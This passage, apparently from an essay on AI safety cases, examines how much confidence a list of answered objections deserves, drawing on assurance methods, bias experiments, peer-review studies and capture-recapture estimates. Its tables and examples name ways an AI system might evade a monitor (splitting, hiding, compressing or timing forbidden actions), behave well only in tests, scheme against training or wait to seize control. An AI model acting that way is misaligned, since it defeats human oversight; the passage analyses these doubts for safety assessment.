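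Eliminative argumentation drops the ordering and counts every doubt equally. Graydon gives the example of engineers who rely on test results to show that their software is safe. They might have tested the wrong version, or a random memory error might have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Eliminating either doubt alone gives a score of 1|2 (one of two doubts eliminated), although the first is a serious worry and the second is close to absurd.

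Graydon reports that the method's inventors expected engineers to leave out trivial doubts, just as they omit trivial hazards from a safety case. But honest analysts can also divide the same doubt into different numbers of pieces. In one of the inventors' own examples, the same evidence for the same claim scores 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through a program or blocks of code. Counting might still work if most doubts were about equally important, but Graydon found no study that had tested this.

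Cohen's original rule would be harsher on the laboratory. Suppose alignment researchers agreed that objection 12, that the system behaves well until it can seize control, was the most dangerous and put it first. A plan that could not answer it would get 0|12 even if it could answer the other eleven, while simple counting would give it 11|12. But researchers would need to know which objections had defeated earlier plans to agree on such an order. Even then, they would learn only which plan was best supported, and that plan might still be too dangerous to use.

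### Why 12|12 can deserve less confidence than 5|6

Two hypothetical laboratories have similar plans. The first lists twelve doubts and eliminates them all, but each is a version of the worry that its monitor will miss a forbidden action. The second lists six doubts about different parts of its plan and eliminates five.

| | First laboratory: the monitor will miss a forbidden action if the system… | Second laboratory |
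|---|---|---|
| 1 | splits it into two steps | The monitor misses forbidden actions. |
| 2 | splits it into ten steps | The overseer passes subtle errors. |
| 3 | spreads it over a day | The overseer and the system share blind spots. |
| 4 | spreads it over a week | The system's aims drift. |
| 5 | divides it between two files | The system behaves well only in tests. |
| 6 | divides it between two computers | The system waits until it can seize control. **(open)** |
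| 7 | gives the file a harmless name | |
| 8 | compresses the file | |
| 9 | writes the code in an unusual language | |
| 10 | hides the code in a comment | |
| 11 | acts at night | |
| 12 | acts during a software update | |

The second laboratory has ruled out every flaw that the first has ruled out, and four others. Its plan deserves more confidence than the first's, however serious the open doubt is, because neither laboratory has dealt with it.

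Some invented probabilities show how large the difference can be. Suppose each plan starts with a 40% chance of being sound, an 8% chance of each flaw on the second list, and a 12% chance of a flaw on neither list. For simplicity, suppose a plan has at most one fatal flaw and that eliminating a doubt rules out that flaw with certainty. The first laboratory has ruled out 8% of the initial probability, so the chance that its plan is sound rises to 40/92, or 43%. The second has ruled out 40%, so its chance rises to 40/60, or 67%.

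If the second laboratory also eliminated its last doubt, its score would be 6|6 and its chance of being sound would be 40/52, or 77%. The remaining 23% would be the chance of a flaw that nobody had listed.

### A positive argument first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, propose an alternative to counting doubts. They note that a team could inflate its count with trivially different doubts, much as the first laboratory did. They compare doubts about an argument to hazards in a machine. Engineers judge a hazard analysis by the record of the method and how diligently the team applied it, not by how many hazards it finds.

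In Assurance 2.0, engineers begin with a positive argument that the system is safe. They divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. As far as possible, the smaller claims must guarantee the larger one, so engineers have to state anything missing from a step as a further claim and support that too.

Critics then attach doubts to particular points in the argument. The engineers can show that a doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a small remaining risk. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that until the engineers do one of these, the claim under attack and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. One unresolved doubt can therefore leave the whole case unsupported, however many others the engineers have resolved.

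The engineers finish only when they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this standard indefeasibility. They calculate an overall probability only for arguments that have met it, and use the result mainly to compare parts of a case and find weak spots.

The laboratory's table contains no positive argument, and adding one could be hard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the reasons a system is safe must already be part of its design, and that a safety case can't create them. They add that finding such reasons may be infeasible for systems built with machine learning, which lack the structure that could supply them.

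Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Taken literally, this would mean that engineers could never finish a case.

An argument that deals with hazards one by one must include a separate claim that the list of hazards is complete. Engineers can support this claim with evidence that they diligently used a well-accepted method for finding hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know the list is complete, so the argument shows only that the team knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

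This still improves on counting, because a critic who suspects the list is incomplete can challenge the claim directly, and the challenge blocks the case until someone resolves it. But the engineers would answer it the same way as for the keypad, by pointing to an accepted method, and the laboratory has no such method.

Aviation regulators can also learn from experience. Suppose they are 90% confident that a type of aircraft has no fault that could cause a catastrophic failure. It would then have at least a 90% chance of never suffering such a failure, however many flights it makes. Flight tests can't remove the remaining 10% doubt, because they may cover only about a thousand flights, while a successful type makes more than a hundred million.

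Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that regulators at first need confidence only in a small fleet for about six months. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. If something does go wrong, regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet, as they did with the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the calculation gives useful results only if the starting confidence is above 90%. Even the better examination in the previous section left confidence in the laboratory's plan at 53%. The aviation industry also survives its crashes and learns from them, whereas the laboratory may not get a second chance. Developers could build a similar record with weaker AI systems, but it would not cover flaws that appear only in stronger ones.

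### An attempt on an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. It examines the claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down.

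The claim rested on seven judgments, and the researchers gave each an illustrative probability between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these probabilities, which assumes the judgments are independent, gave 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to 150%, so this method gave zero confidence.

To reach 95% confidence by either method, the researchers would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each judgment. They thought this would be extremely hard, since one of the judgments was whether executives would shut down their own product. The argument they assessed was also only a fragment of a much larger case. Bloomfield and Rushby found the same problem in a general example. If every claim at the bottom of an argument deserves 99% confidence, and each claim higher up depends on four below it, confidence in the top claim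 falls to 7% after four levels.

Counting and multiplying can mislead in opposite directions. A team can raise its count by listing and answering more doubts. When probabilities are multiplied, each added claim that is at all uncertain lowers the result, so a more thorough argument can score lower than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers correct for this by adjusting the numbers by hand, but the Arcadia researchers object that such adjustments are subjective.

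The Arcadia example also supports Graydon's point about unequal doubts. Again using illustrative figures, the researchers calculated that refuting one doubt would raise confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting another would raise it only to 20%, even though each would add one to a count of answered doubts.

To make their probabilities less arbitrary, the researchers tried a panel of fifty experts, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The panel considered eight doubts about a published template for a cyber safety case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being correct, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, a 19% chance.

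The results varied little over ten runs, which shows only that the method is repeatable. The simulated experts were copies of one model and could easily share its mistakes. In an earlier test on 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities had been better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers could check those forecasts against what had happened, but they had no such check for the estimate about scheming.

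The Arcadia researchers cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of methods for putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

The study also includes a checklist of doubts for AI developers, and one entry covers unknown unknowns, meaning ways of failing that nobody involved has thought of. Developers use it to check whether they have acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. In the example of a good answer, the team describes the limits of its evidence and makes a plan to monitor for unforeseen risks. A team could do both without discovering a new flaw. Another entry is more demanding, because in its example the team includes at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature.

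The researchers recognize that if the developer doubts its monitoring would detect a new kind of attack, it has to estimate the risk from attacks nobody has foreseen. They suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that people can withstand a failure they did not predict. For the official, this would mean limiting the damage the system could do if the whole argument for the plan were wrong.

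The Arcadia researchers leave open whether eliminating a doubt should increase confidence or only restore the confidence lost to the doubt. The answer depends on whether the official had already allowed for the doubt. In the example of the two laboratories, the official had given a flaw in the monitor an 8% chance, so ruling it out raised confidence from 40% to 43%. If critics raise a serious flaw that the official had never considered, confidence should fall first, and a good reply may only bring it back to where it was. Confidence could also end up lower than before, because an official who missed one serious flaw may have missed others.

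## Experiments on how a list of objections affects judgement

The official has read twelve objections and must now judge how likely it is that a thirteenth, fatal one is missing. Psychologists have studied this sort of judgment since the 1970s and have found that people tend to treat a list of possible failures as nearly complete, which is known as completeness bias. The length and wording of a list can also change how likely a failure seems, even when the facts stay the same.

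### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram, called a fault tree because it branches from a failure into possible causes, had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

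Two more groups of students saw shorter trees, each missing three of the named branches. Their instructions included a warning that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. In a repeat of the study, professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, saw either the full tree or the first short one. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers.

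| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, short tree 1 | Students, short tree 2 | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, short tree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% | 11% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed | 10% | 23% |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% | 25% | removed |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | removed | 5% | 7% |
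| Mischief | 5% | removed | 7% | 3% | removed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| **What "all other problems" should have reached** | | **47%** | **61%** | | **44%** |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have added 39 points to "all other problems", bringing it to 47%. They put it at 14% and gave most of the missing share to the battery and the fuel system.

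Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. With the same branches missing, they moved about 41% of those branches' share to "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. However, only 29 mechanics took part, and they still gave the category just under half of what it should have had.

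Managers also did poorly at judging what a fault tree left out. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) removed six of the twelve causes in one branch of a tree and showed the shortened tree to managers in the hospitality industry. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, the managers put very little of the probability of those six causes under "all other".

In these studies, people estimated how failures divide among causes, but the official wants to know how likely failure is. In a second study of the car, people also estimated that likelihood. Those who saw a short tree thought a car less likely to fail to start than did those who saw the full one.

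Completeness bias would lead the official to overestimate coverage. Suppose the plan has a 10% prior chance of being sound, and a valid objection has a 5% chance of being wrongly dismissed. An official who took coverage to be 95% when it was really 70% would then give the plan a 53% chance of being sound instead of 25%.

### Why people overlook what is missing

The simplest explanation is that people don't think of causes that nobody has mentioned. Psychologists call this availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another possible explanation is that the categories are ambiguous, so someone who thinks of a corroded cable may count it as a battery problem because the tree no longer has a branch for the starting system. People may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

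Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility against each other as explanations for the bias. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever causes or categories were unclear. They could trace none of the bias to credibility, although people had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like.

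The result for credibility matters because trust in whoever wrote the list could have justified overlooking what it left out. An official who knows that skilled critics spent a year on the laboratory's plan has some reason to think they would have listed any serious flaw. The people in this experiment overlooked causes because the causes hadn't occurred to them, not because they had made that inference. An official could likewise overlook flaws missing from a list that somebody wrote in an afternoon.

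Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that these explanations are incomplete. They think people begin by giving every listed possibility equal probability and then adjust too little, so the number of branches matters whatever is in them. "All other problems" would start at 14% in a tree with seven branches and at 25% in a tree with four. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect in their studies, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

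If they are right, the layout of the laboratory's table could influence the official before any of the replies do. With twelve objections and a row for "something else", the official would start by giving the unlisted flaw a share of about 8%. If the laboratory grouped the same objections under three headings, that starting share would be 25%.

### How naming the ways to fail changes a probability

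A list can also affect the judged chance of failure as a whole. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain how in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If H is one hypothesis, A is the alternative and s is support, then

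judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

If H is a general description and H₁ to Hₙ are the separate cases it covers, the theory adds that

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

Naming the cases is called unpacking. It can remind people of cases they had forgotten or make the ones they remembered more prominent. For example, people gave a higher probability to death from "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to death from "homicide", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

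As an invented example, suppose the official assigns a support of 6 to "the plan works" and 2 to "the plan fails", and so gives the plan a 75% chance of success. A critic then asks about three kinds of failure separately. The official assigns 1.5 to the overseer missing errors, 1 to the system's aims drifting and 1.5 to the system seizing control. Failure now has a total support of 4, so the chance of success drops to 60%, even though the official has learned nothing new about the plan.

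The laboratory can use the same effect by listing all the ways its plan could succeed. Fischhoff and colleagues found a related effect in the car experiment, where splitting the branch for one cause into two made that cause seem more important.

Estimates for the separate cases can also add up to impossible totals. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, cites a study in which physicians estimated the chances of various outcomes for a hypothetical heart patient. Their answers added up to 164% on average.

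Slovic and colleagues give a historical example of how discussion alone can make a remote danger seem larger. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly said that new organisms could escape and cause contamination. They soon regretted it, because people debating the issue forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Likewise, an official who reads several vivid accounts of objection 12, that the system behaves well until it can seize control, could become too worried about it.

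### Unlikely examples can have the opposite effect

Unpacking doesn't always raise the judged probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States to judge short descriptions. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. For others, the question named a likely example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or an unlikely one, "horses or some other types of pets".

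Across all the descriptions, the average answer was 56% when the question named no example, 57% when it named a likely one, and 45% when it named an unlikely one. Under the rules of probability, naming the unlikely example should not have changed the answer, because the category already included it.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people picture the typical members of a category, so an unlikely example makes the whole category seem less likely. The example had to be part of the question to have this effect, and merely remembering it wasn't enough. When students studied a list of words that included "horses" before answering the general question, their average stayed at 55%.

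So a list of objections can lead the official to overestimate or underestimate the chance of failure. Critics could make failure seem more likely by listing ten versions of objection 4, about splitting a forbidden action into harmless steps. The laboratory could make failure seem less likely by adding far-fetched objections. For example, "the overseer fails because of a solar flare, a staff strike or some other cause" may sound less likely than "the overseer fails".

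It is unclear how strong the second effect would be for a technical argument. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people may average the support when they judge by resemblance, as with Sarah, and add it up when they think about frequencies or reasons. Objections are reasons, so a longer list may usually increase the judged risk. Hadjichristidis and colleagues also point out that the original effect is less reliable than support theory implies, because researchers have sometimes failed to find it where they expected to.

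### Why an answered objection persuades

The laboratory's table replies to every objection, but none of these experiments included replies. Research on persuasion is closer to the table's format. Communication researchers Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) each combined the results of many earlier experiments and found that messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than messages that left them out. O'Keefe also found that, outside advertising, messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than messages that left them out.

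The laboratory therefore has a reason to answer objections whether or not its plan is sound. Good refutations should persuade people, but the format can also make a bad reply more convincing, which would increase wrongful dismissal. With the same 10% prior and 95% coverage, an increase in the rate of wrongful dismissal from 5% to 15% would lower the plan's chance of being sound from 53% to 37%.

People may also feel well informed when they have seen only part of the argument. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 Americans read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and a neutral fact. The other two groups each read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

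The groups that read half the information felt as well informed and as competent to decide as the group that read all of it. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one (71 versus 65 on a scale from 0 to 100). Compared with people who read both sides, people who read only the arguments for merging were 33 percentage points more likely to recommend it, and people who read only the other side were 32 points less likely.

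Some participants who had read half the information then read the rest. Their confidence fell by about four points, and as a group they ended up recommending the merger about as often as people who had read everything at once. The missing arguments still had an effect when supplied later, but nobody can give the official an objection that no critic has thought of.

A little technical knowledge can have a similar effect. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes experiments in which people made medical diagnoses, some using a sheet about symptoms. Even this brief information made people substantially overconfident, which affected their later decisions. In one experiment, people could choose when to stop looking for information, and those with the extra knowledge were no more accurate than the others. An official who has just learned the subject from the laboratory's own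 table may become overconfident in the same way.

### When another objection is hard to think of

*When Debiasing Backfires*, by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, shows that the difficulty of thinking of something can mislead people. If the official struggles for an hour to find a thirteenth objection and gives up, they would naturally conclude, perhaps wrongly, that there probably isn't one.

In one experiment, 56 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A control group was not told who won, and gave either side a 55% chance on average. The other students were told that one side had won, and had to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won. Those asked for two gave the losing side a 45% chance. Those asked for ten listed about seven on average, but gave it only a 24% chance.

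A second experiment, with 79 students, confirmed that people found it harder to list ten ways than two. Sanna and colleagues conclude that students took the difficulty as a sign that few such ways existed. In an earlier study they cite, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall six. The pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty on distracting music.

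Eva and Hartmann's theorem shows that a failed search can be evidence. In the experiment, though, the difficulty came from the number the researchers asked for, which had nothing to do with the war. The official's difficulty could come from tiredness, inexperience or a problem too hard for people to understand. To learn anything from it, the official would have to know how well the same critics do with plans that have a hidden flaw.

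*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found the same effect with fault trees. People who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems", apparently because the task felt harder. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while those who knew more relied on the reasons themselves. The more knowledgeable group was also less biased by missing branches, though they still adjusted too little.

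### Remedies that researchers have tried

One remedy is to have people think of more causes. The fault-tree results suggest that this may help experts, who attend to the causes they come up with. It can backfire with less knowledgeable people, because they notice how hard it is to think of them. An official could avoid this by asking several people for two new objections each instead of one person for ten.

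Listing reasons against one's own answer has had mixed results. Sanna and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced, but did not remove, hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been inevitable. In their second experiment, students who knew which side had won a war gave that side, in retrospect, a 58% probability of winning. Thinking of two ways the war could have gone differently lowered this to 54%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while thinking of ten raised it to 68%.

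Teaching people about probability reduces their overconfidence a little. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. The researchers then gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability and overconfidence. The new group gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for about a third of their answers, compared with about half in the first group. But when the new group gave such odds, they were right only 83% of the time, and they should have been right at least 98% of the time.

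Hill tested a remedy closer to the official's problem. Search teams looking for a lost person mark out an area and estimate the chance that the person is in it. The rest of the world corresponds to "all other problems". Hill says the most common reason for failing to find someone in reasonable time is that the person had left the area and planners were too slow to extend it.

Hill gave a map and a story about a missing deer hunter to 32 people trained in search planning. They first estimated the chance that the hunter had left the search area. Half then considered five routes by which he could have left, and the others considered five parts of the area where he could still be. When they all estimated again, the first group raised their estimates by about four percentage points, and the second group lowered theirs by nearly three. The difference in task accounted for roughly 15% of the variation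 in how people changed their estimates, excluding variation explained by the other measured factors (partial eta squared = 0.145).

Four points is a small change compared with the same planners' estimates for the five individual routes, which added up to 72% on average. They had initially put the overall chance that the hunter had left at 19%, and after naming every route they raised it only to 22%. Most participants didn't raise their estimates at all, and the more experienced planners were, if anything, more likely to raise theirs than the less experienced ones.

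In a premortem, a better-known version of this remedy, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. Hill cites three studies, published between 1980 and 2010, in which techniques of this general kind significantly reduced overconfidence.

But lower confidence is not always more accurate. Hill's missing hunter was fictional, so there was no right answer to compare the estimates with. Hill also warns that the remedy could lead planners to abandon the search area too early, since the first searchers often walk past the missing person. Hill suggests having half of the planners consider the search area and the other half consider the ways out of it. The official could divide a panel in the same way, and ask half of its members to write down how the plan might fail before they see the laboratory's table.

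### What carries over to an untested plan

Several of these tasks had answers that the researchers could check, such as which cause of death was more common. In the car experiment, they knew which branches they had removed. But they based the correct figures for "all other problems" on estimates from people who saw the full tree, and those people could also have been wrong about cars. The experiment therefore shows that people don't allow for omissions consistently, but not how many breakdowns have causes outside the tree.

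Nobody has a full tree for the laboratory's plan, so nobody can calculate how much room the official should leave for unlisted flaws. The official can't take a correction from the mechanics' results either, because a mechanic with 15 years' experience has seen many cars that wouldn't start, while no alignment researcher has seen a superhuman system fail. Experts can do badly even in a mature field when a question goes beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

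The official could still repeat the car experiment with the laboratory's table by showing all twelve objections to one group of colleagues and only six to another. Both groups would estimate the chance that the plan has a fatal flaw missing from their table. If the second group's estimate was hardly any higher, the official would know that these colleagues don't notice what a table leaves out, and should distrust their estimates for the full table. The test would not show how many flaws the full table is missing, because that depends on how many flaws critics usually find.

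## How many flaws critics find

The official can't measure what share of the flaws in the laboratory's plan the critics found, because nobody knows which flaws the plan has. Researchers in other fields plant errors in a document and count how many the reviewers report. Medical journals have done this since the 1990s, and reviewers have missed many of the errors.

### What medical reviewers caught

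Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, studied 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers in turn, and the researchers had inserted nine major errors into each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Some then took a short training course, but the averages for the second and third papers were only 2.71 and 3.0.

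According to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes openness in scientific publishing, the trained groups found significantly more major errors than the others soon after training, but this advantage was gone six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the results varied considerably between trials.

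Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, in which something other than chance influenced which patients got which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

Two experiments from 1998 had similar results. Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and the 221 reviewers who replied commented on two of them on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented drug trial with ten major errors. About two-thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. That fault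 is an undercutting defeater, like objection 12, because it lies in the step from the evidence to the claim.

Some of these counts are low because reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. One reviewer in a BMJ test later told Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors that reviewers found in Schroter and colleagues' first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to catch any given error, the figure would have been at most about 1.4, so they must have differed in skill or in how long they kept looking.

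The reviewers also had an easier job than the laboratory's critics because catching any one of a paper's nine major errors would give an editor enough reason to reject it. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each error will catch at least one of the nine 95% of the time, but will miss a plan's single fatal flaw 71% of the time.

Reviewers may also search less thoroughly when they like the conclusion. Emerson and colleagues gave each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that reviewers found more errors in the version with no positive finding. People who hope the laboratory's plan will work could be similarly lenient.

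### From one reviewer to many

A laboratory can hire more than one critic. If each has an independent chance d of catching a flaw, the chance that at least one of n critics catches it is

coverage = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

At the BMJ reviewers' rate of 29%, ten critics would catch a flaw 97% of the time. But 29% is an average over easy and hard errors, and the formula gives much lower coverage for the hard ones. The last row of the table assumes that half of all fatal flaws are easy and half are hard. Each critic has a 53% chance of catching an easy flaw and a 5% chance of catching a hard one, which still averages 29%.

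| Chance that one critic catches the flaw | 3 critics | 10 critics | 30 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 64% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 53% for half of flaws, 5% for the other half | 52% | 70% | 89% |

In the mixed case, ten critics catch nearly every easy flaw and 40% of the hard ones, so coverage is 70%. Adding more critics helps only with the hard flaws, and slowly. It would take about 70 critics to catch a flaw that each has a 5% chance of finding as reliably as ten critics catch one that each has a 29% chance of finding.

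With the same 10% prior and 5% rate of wrongful dismissal as before, a plan that survives has a nearly 60% chance of being sound if coverage is 97%, but only a 25% chance if coverage is 70%. An official who knew only the critics' average success rate could not tell which figure applied.

Critics with the same training also add less than the formula suggests, because they tend to overlook the same things. Ten machine-learning researchers might all be good at spotting a badly designed test and poor at spotting a way for staff to get around a security rule. For the second kind of flaw, d might be only 5% for each of them. If the laboratory then adds a security specialist with a 30% chance of seeing the problem, coverage of that flaw rises from 40% to 58%. The laboratory would need seven more machine-learning researchers to get the same improvement.

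### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. They catch some deer, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. If a third of the second group has marks, they infer that they marked about a third of all the deer. Software engineers have adapted the method to estimate how many defects an inspection missed.

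Suppose two teams examine the laboratory's plan separately. Team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, of which 4 are on both lists. Team B has therefore found a third of team A's flaws. If it has also found a third of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 30. In general, when the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m of them,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists contain 18 different flaws, so an estimated 12 remain unfound. If the teams had found 8 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimated total would have been 15, with one unfound.

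With more critics, it helps to look at how many people found each flaw. *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* describes recording this in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each problem. One common estimator, by the statistician Anne Chao, uses only the number of flaws that exactly one critic found (f₁) and the number that exactly two found (f₂):

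estimated number unfound = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If 8 of the flaws were each found by only one critic and another 4 were each found by exactly two, the estimate is 8²/(2 × 4), or 8 unfound flaws. When most of the known flaws were each found by only one critic, this suggests that the search is far from finished.

Eick and colleagues were the first to use the method on software inspections, in the early 1990s. They had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors, who said the estimates seemed plausible. That is weak support, because inspectors who overlooked a defect would not notice if the estimate left it out.

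*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a much better test. It used records from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had searched alone for defects in eight versions of requirements documents. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. Briand and colleagues formed every possible smaller team from these inspectors and compared the estimates from six estimators with the known totals.

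Estimates of the number of defects were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was good enough for practical use. One of the better estimators for three inspectors was typically 27% too low, and others were occasionally far too high, with one estimate about 15 times the true number. With four or more inspectors, the best estimators were those that allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

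The simple formula underestimates the number of flaws because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a plan has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 60% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 12 easy flaws and 1 hard one, and both teams find about 7 of the same flaws, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 13 × 13 / 7.25, or about 23 flaws, when the true number is 40. Since the teams found about 19 flaws between them, the official would think that four or five remained, when there would be about 21.

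More generally, if v is the variance of the chance of detection across flaws divided by the square of its average, two equally skilled teams will tend to produce an estimate of

true total / (1 + v)

In the example, v is about 0.7. The estimate is right only when v is zero, and the more the flaws differ in difficulty, the further it falls short. Teams that talk to each other also lower the estimate, because they find more of the same flaws. Teams that specialize in different parts of a plan find fewer of the same flaws, which can make the estimate too high.

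Another approach is to plant flaws, as the medical researchers did and as the software engineer Harlan Mills suggested in 1972. If testers find 60% of the planted defects, they have presumably found about 60% of the real ones. Briand and colleagues relay an objection from Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, so this method also makes a search look more complete than it was.

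More encouragingly, Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. People did far worse in the fault-tree experiments. Inspectors may do better because missed defects tend to turn up later, so they learn how much they usually overlook. Critics of plans for superhuman AI have not had this feedback.

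The laboratory could still use these methods with little effort. It could have two teams write their objections before either sees the other's list, and plant a few known flaws in the copies they read. If the lists overlap little, or the teams miss many of the planted flaws, the laboratory would have a good reason to delay. A large overlap and a good score would be weaker evidence in the proposal's favor, because both methods tend to underestimate how many flaws remain.

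### Why many repaired flaws can be a bad sign

The laboratory may say that critics found twelve flaws in its plan and that it has repaired them all. The plan then has twelve fewer ways to fail, but it isn't necessarily safer than a plan in which critics found only three, because the twelve flaws are also evidence about how the laboratory works.

Suppose careful laboratories produce plans with 4 fatal flaws on average and careless ones produce plans with 20. The number of flaws per plan varies randomly around each average (a Poisson distribution). The official can't tell which kind of laboratory wrote the plan, and critics find 70% of the flaws in plans from either kind.

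| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flaws | 4 | 20 |
| Average number found and repaired | 2.8 | 14 |
| Average number left | 1.2 | 6 |
| Chance that none are left | 30% | 0.2% |

If critics find three flaws, the laboratory is almost certainly careful, and its repaired plan has about a 30% chance of being sound. If they find twelve, the laboratory is almost certainly careless. Its repaired plan probably has about six flaws left and has almost no chance of being sound.

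The effect depends on the official being unsure how many flaws to expect. An official who already knew that the laboratory was careful would expect 1.2 flaws to remain whether the critics had found three or twelve. This is because the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution, and once its average is known, the number found is independent of the number missed. If a plan could have only a fixed number of flaws, like the four blocks of code in the earlier example, each one found would leave one fewer.

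A long list of flaws can also come from unusually good critics. Briand and colleagues describe companies that compare the number of defects found in an inspection with their historical average, and point out that this can mislead in both directions. A poor inspection of a bad document and a good inspection of a good document may both find only a few defects. Checking how many flaws separate teams find in common helps to tell these cases apart. If two teams each find the same three flaws, the plan is probably in decent shape, but if each finds three and none match, neither has searched well.

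Each repair could also add a flaw that the critics have not looked for. Critics should therefore examine the whole repaired plan again instead of only checking that the laboratory fixed the flaws they reported.

### What AI reviewers catch

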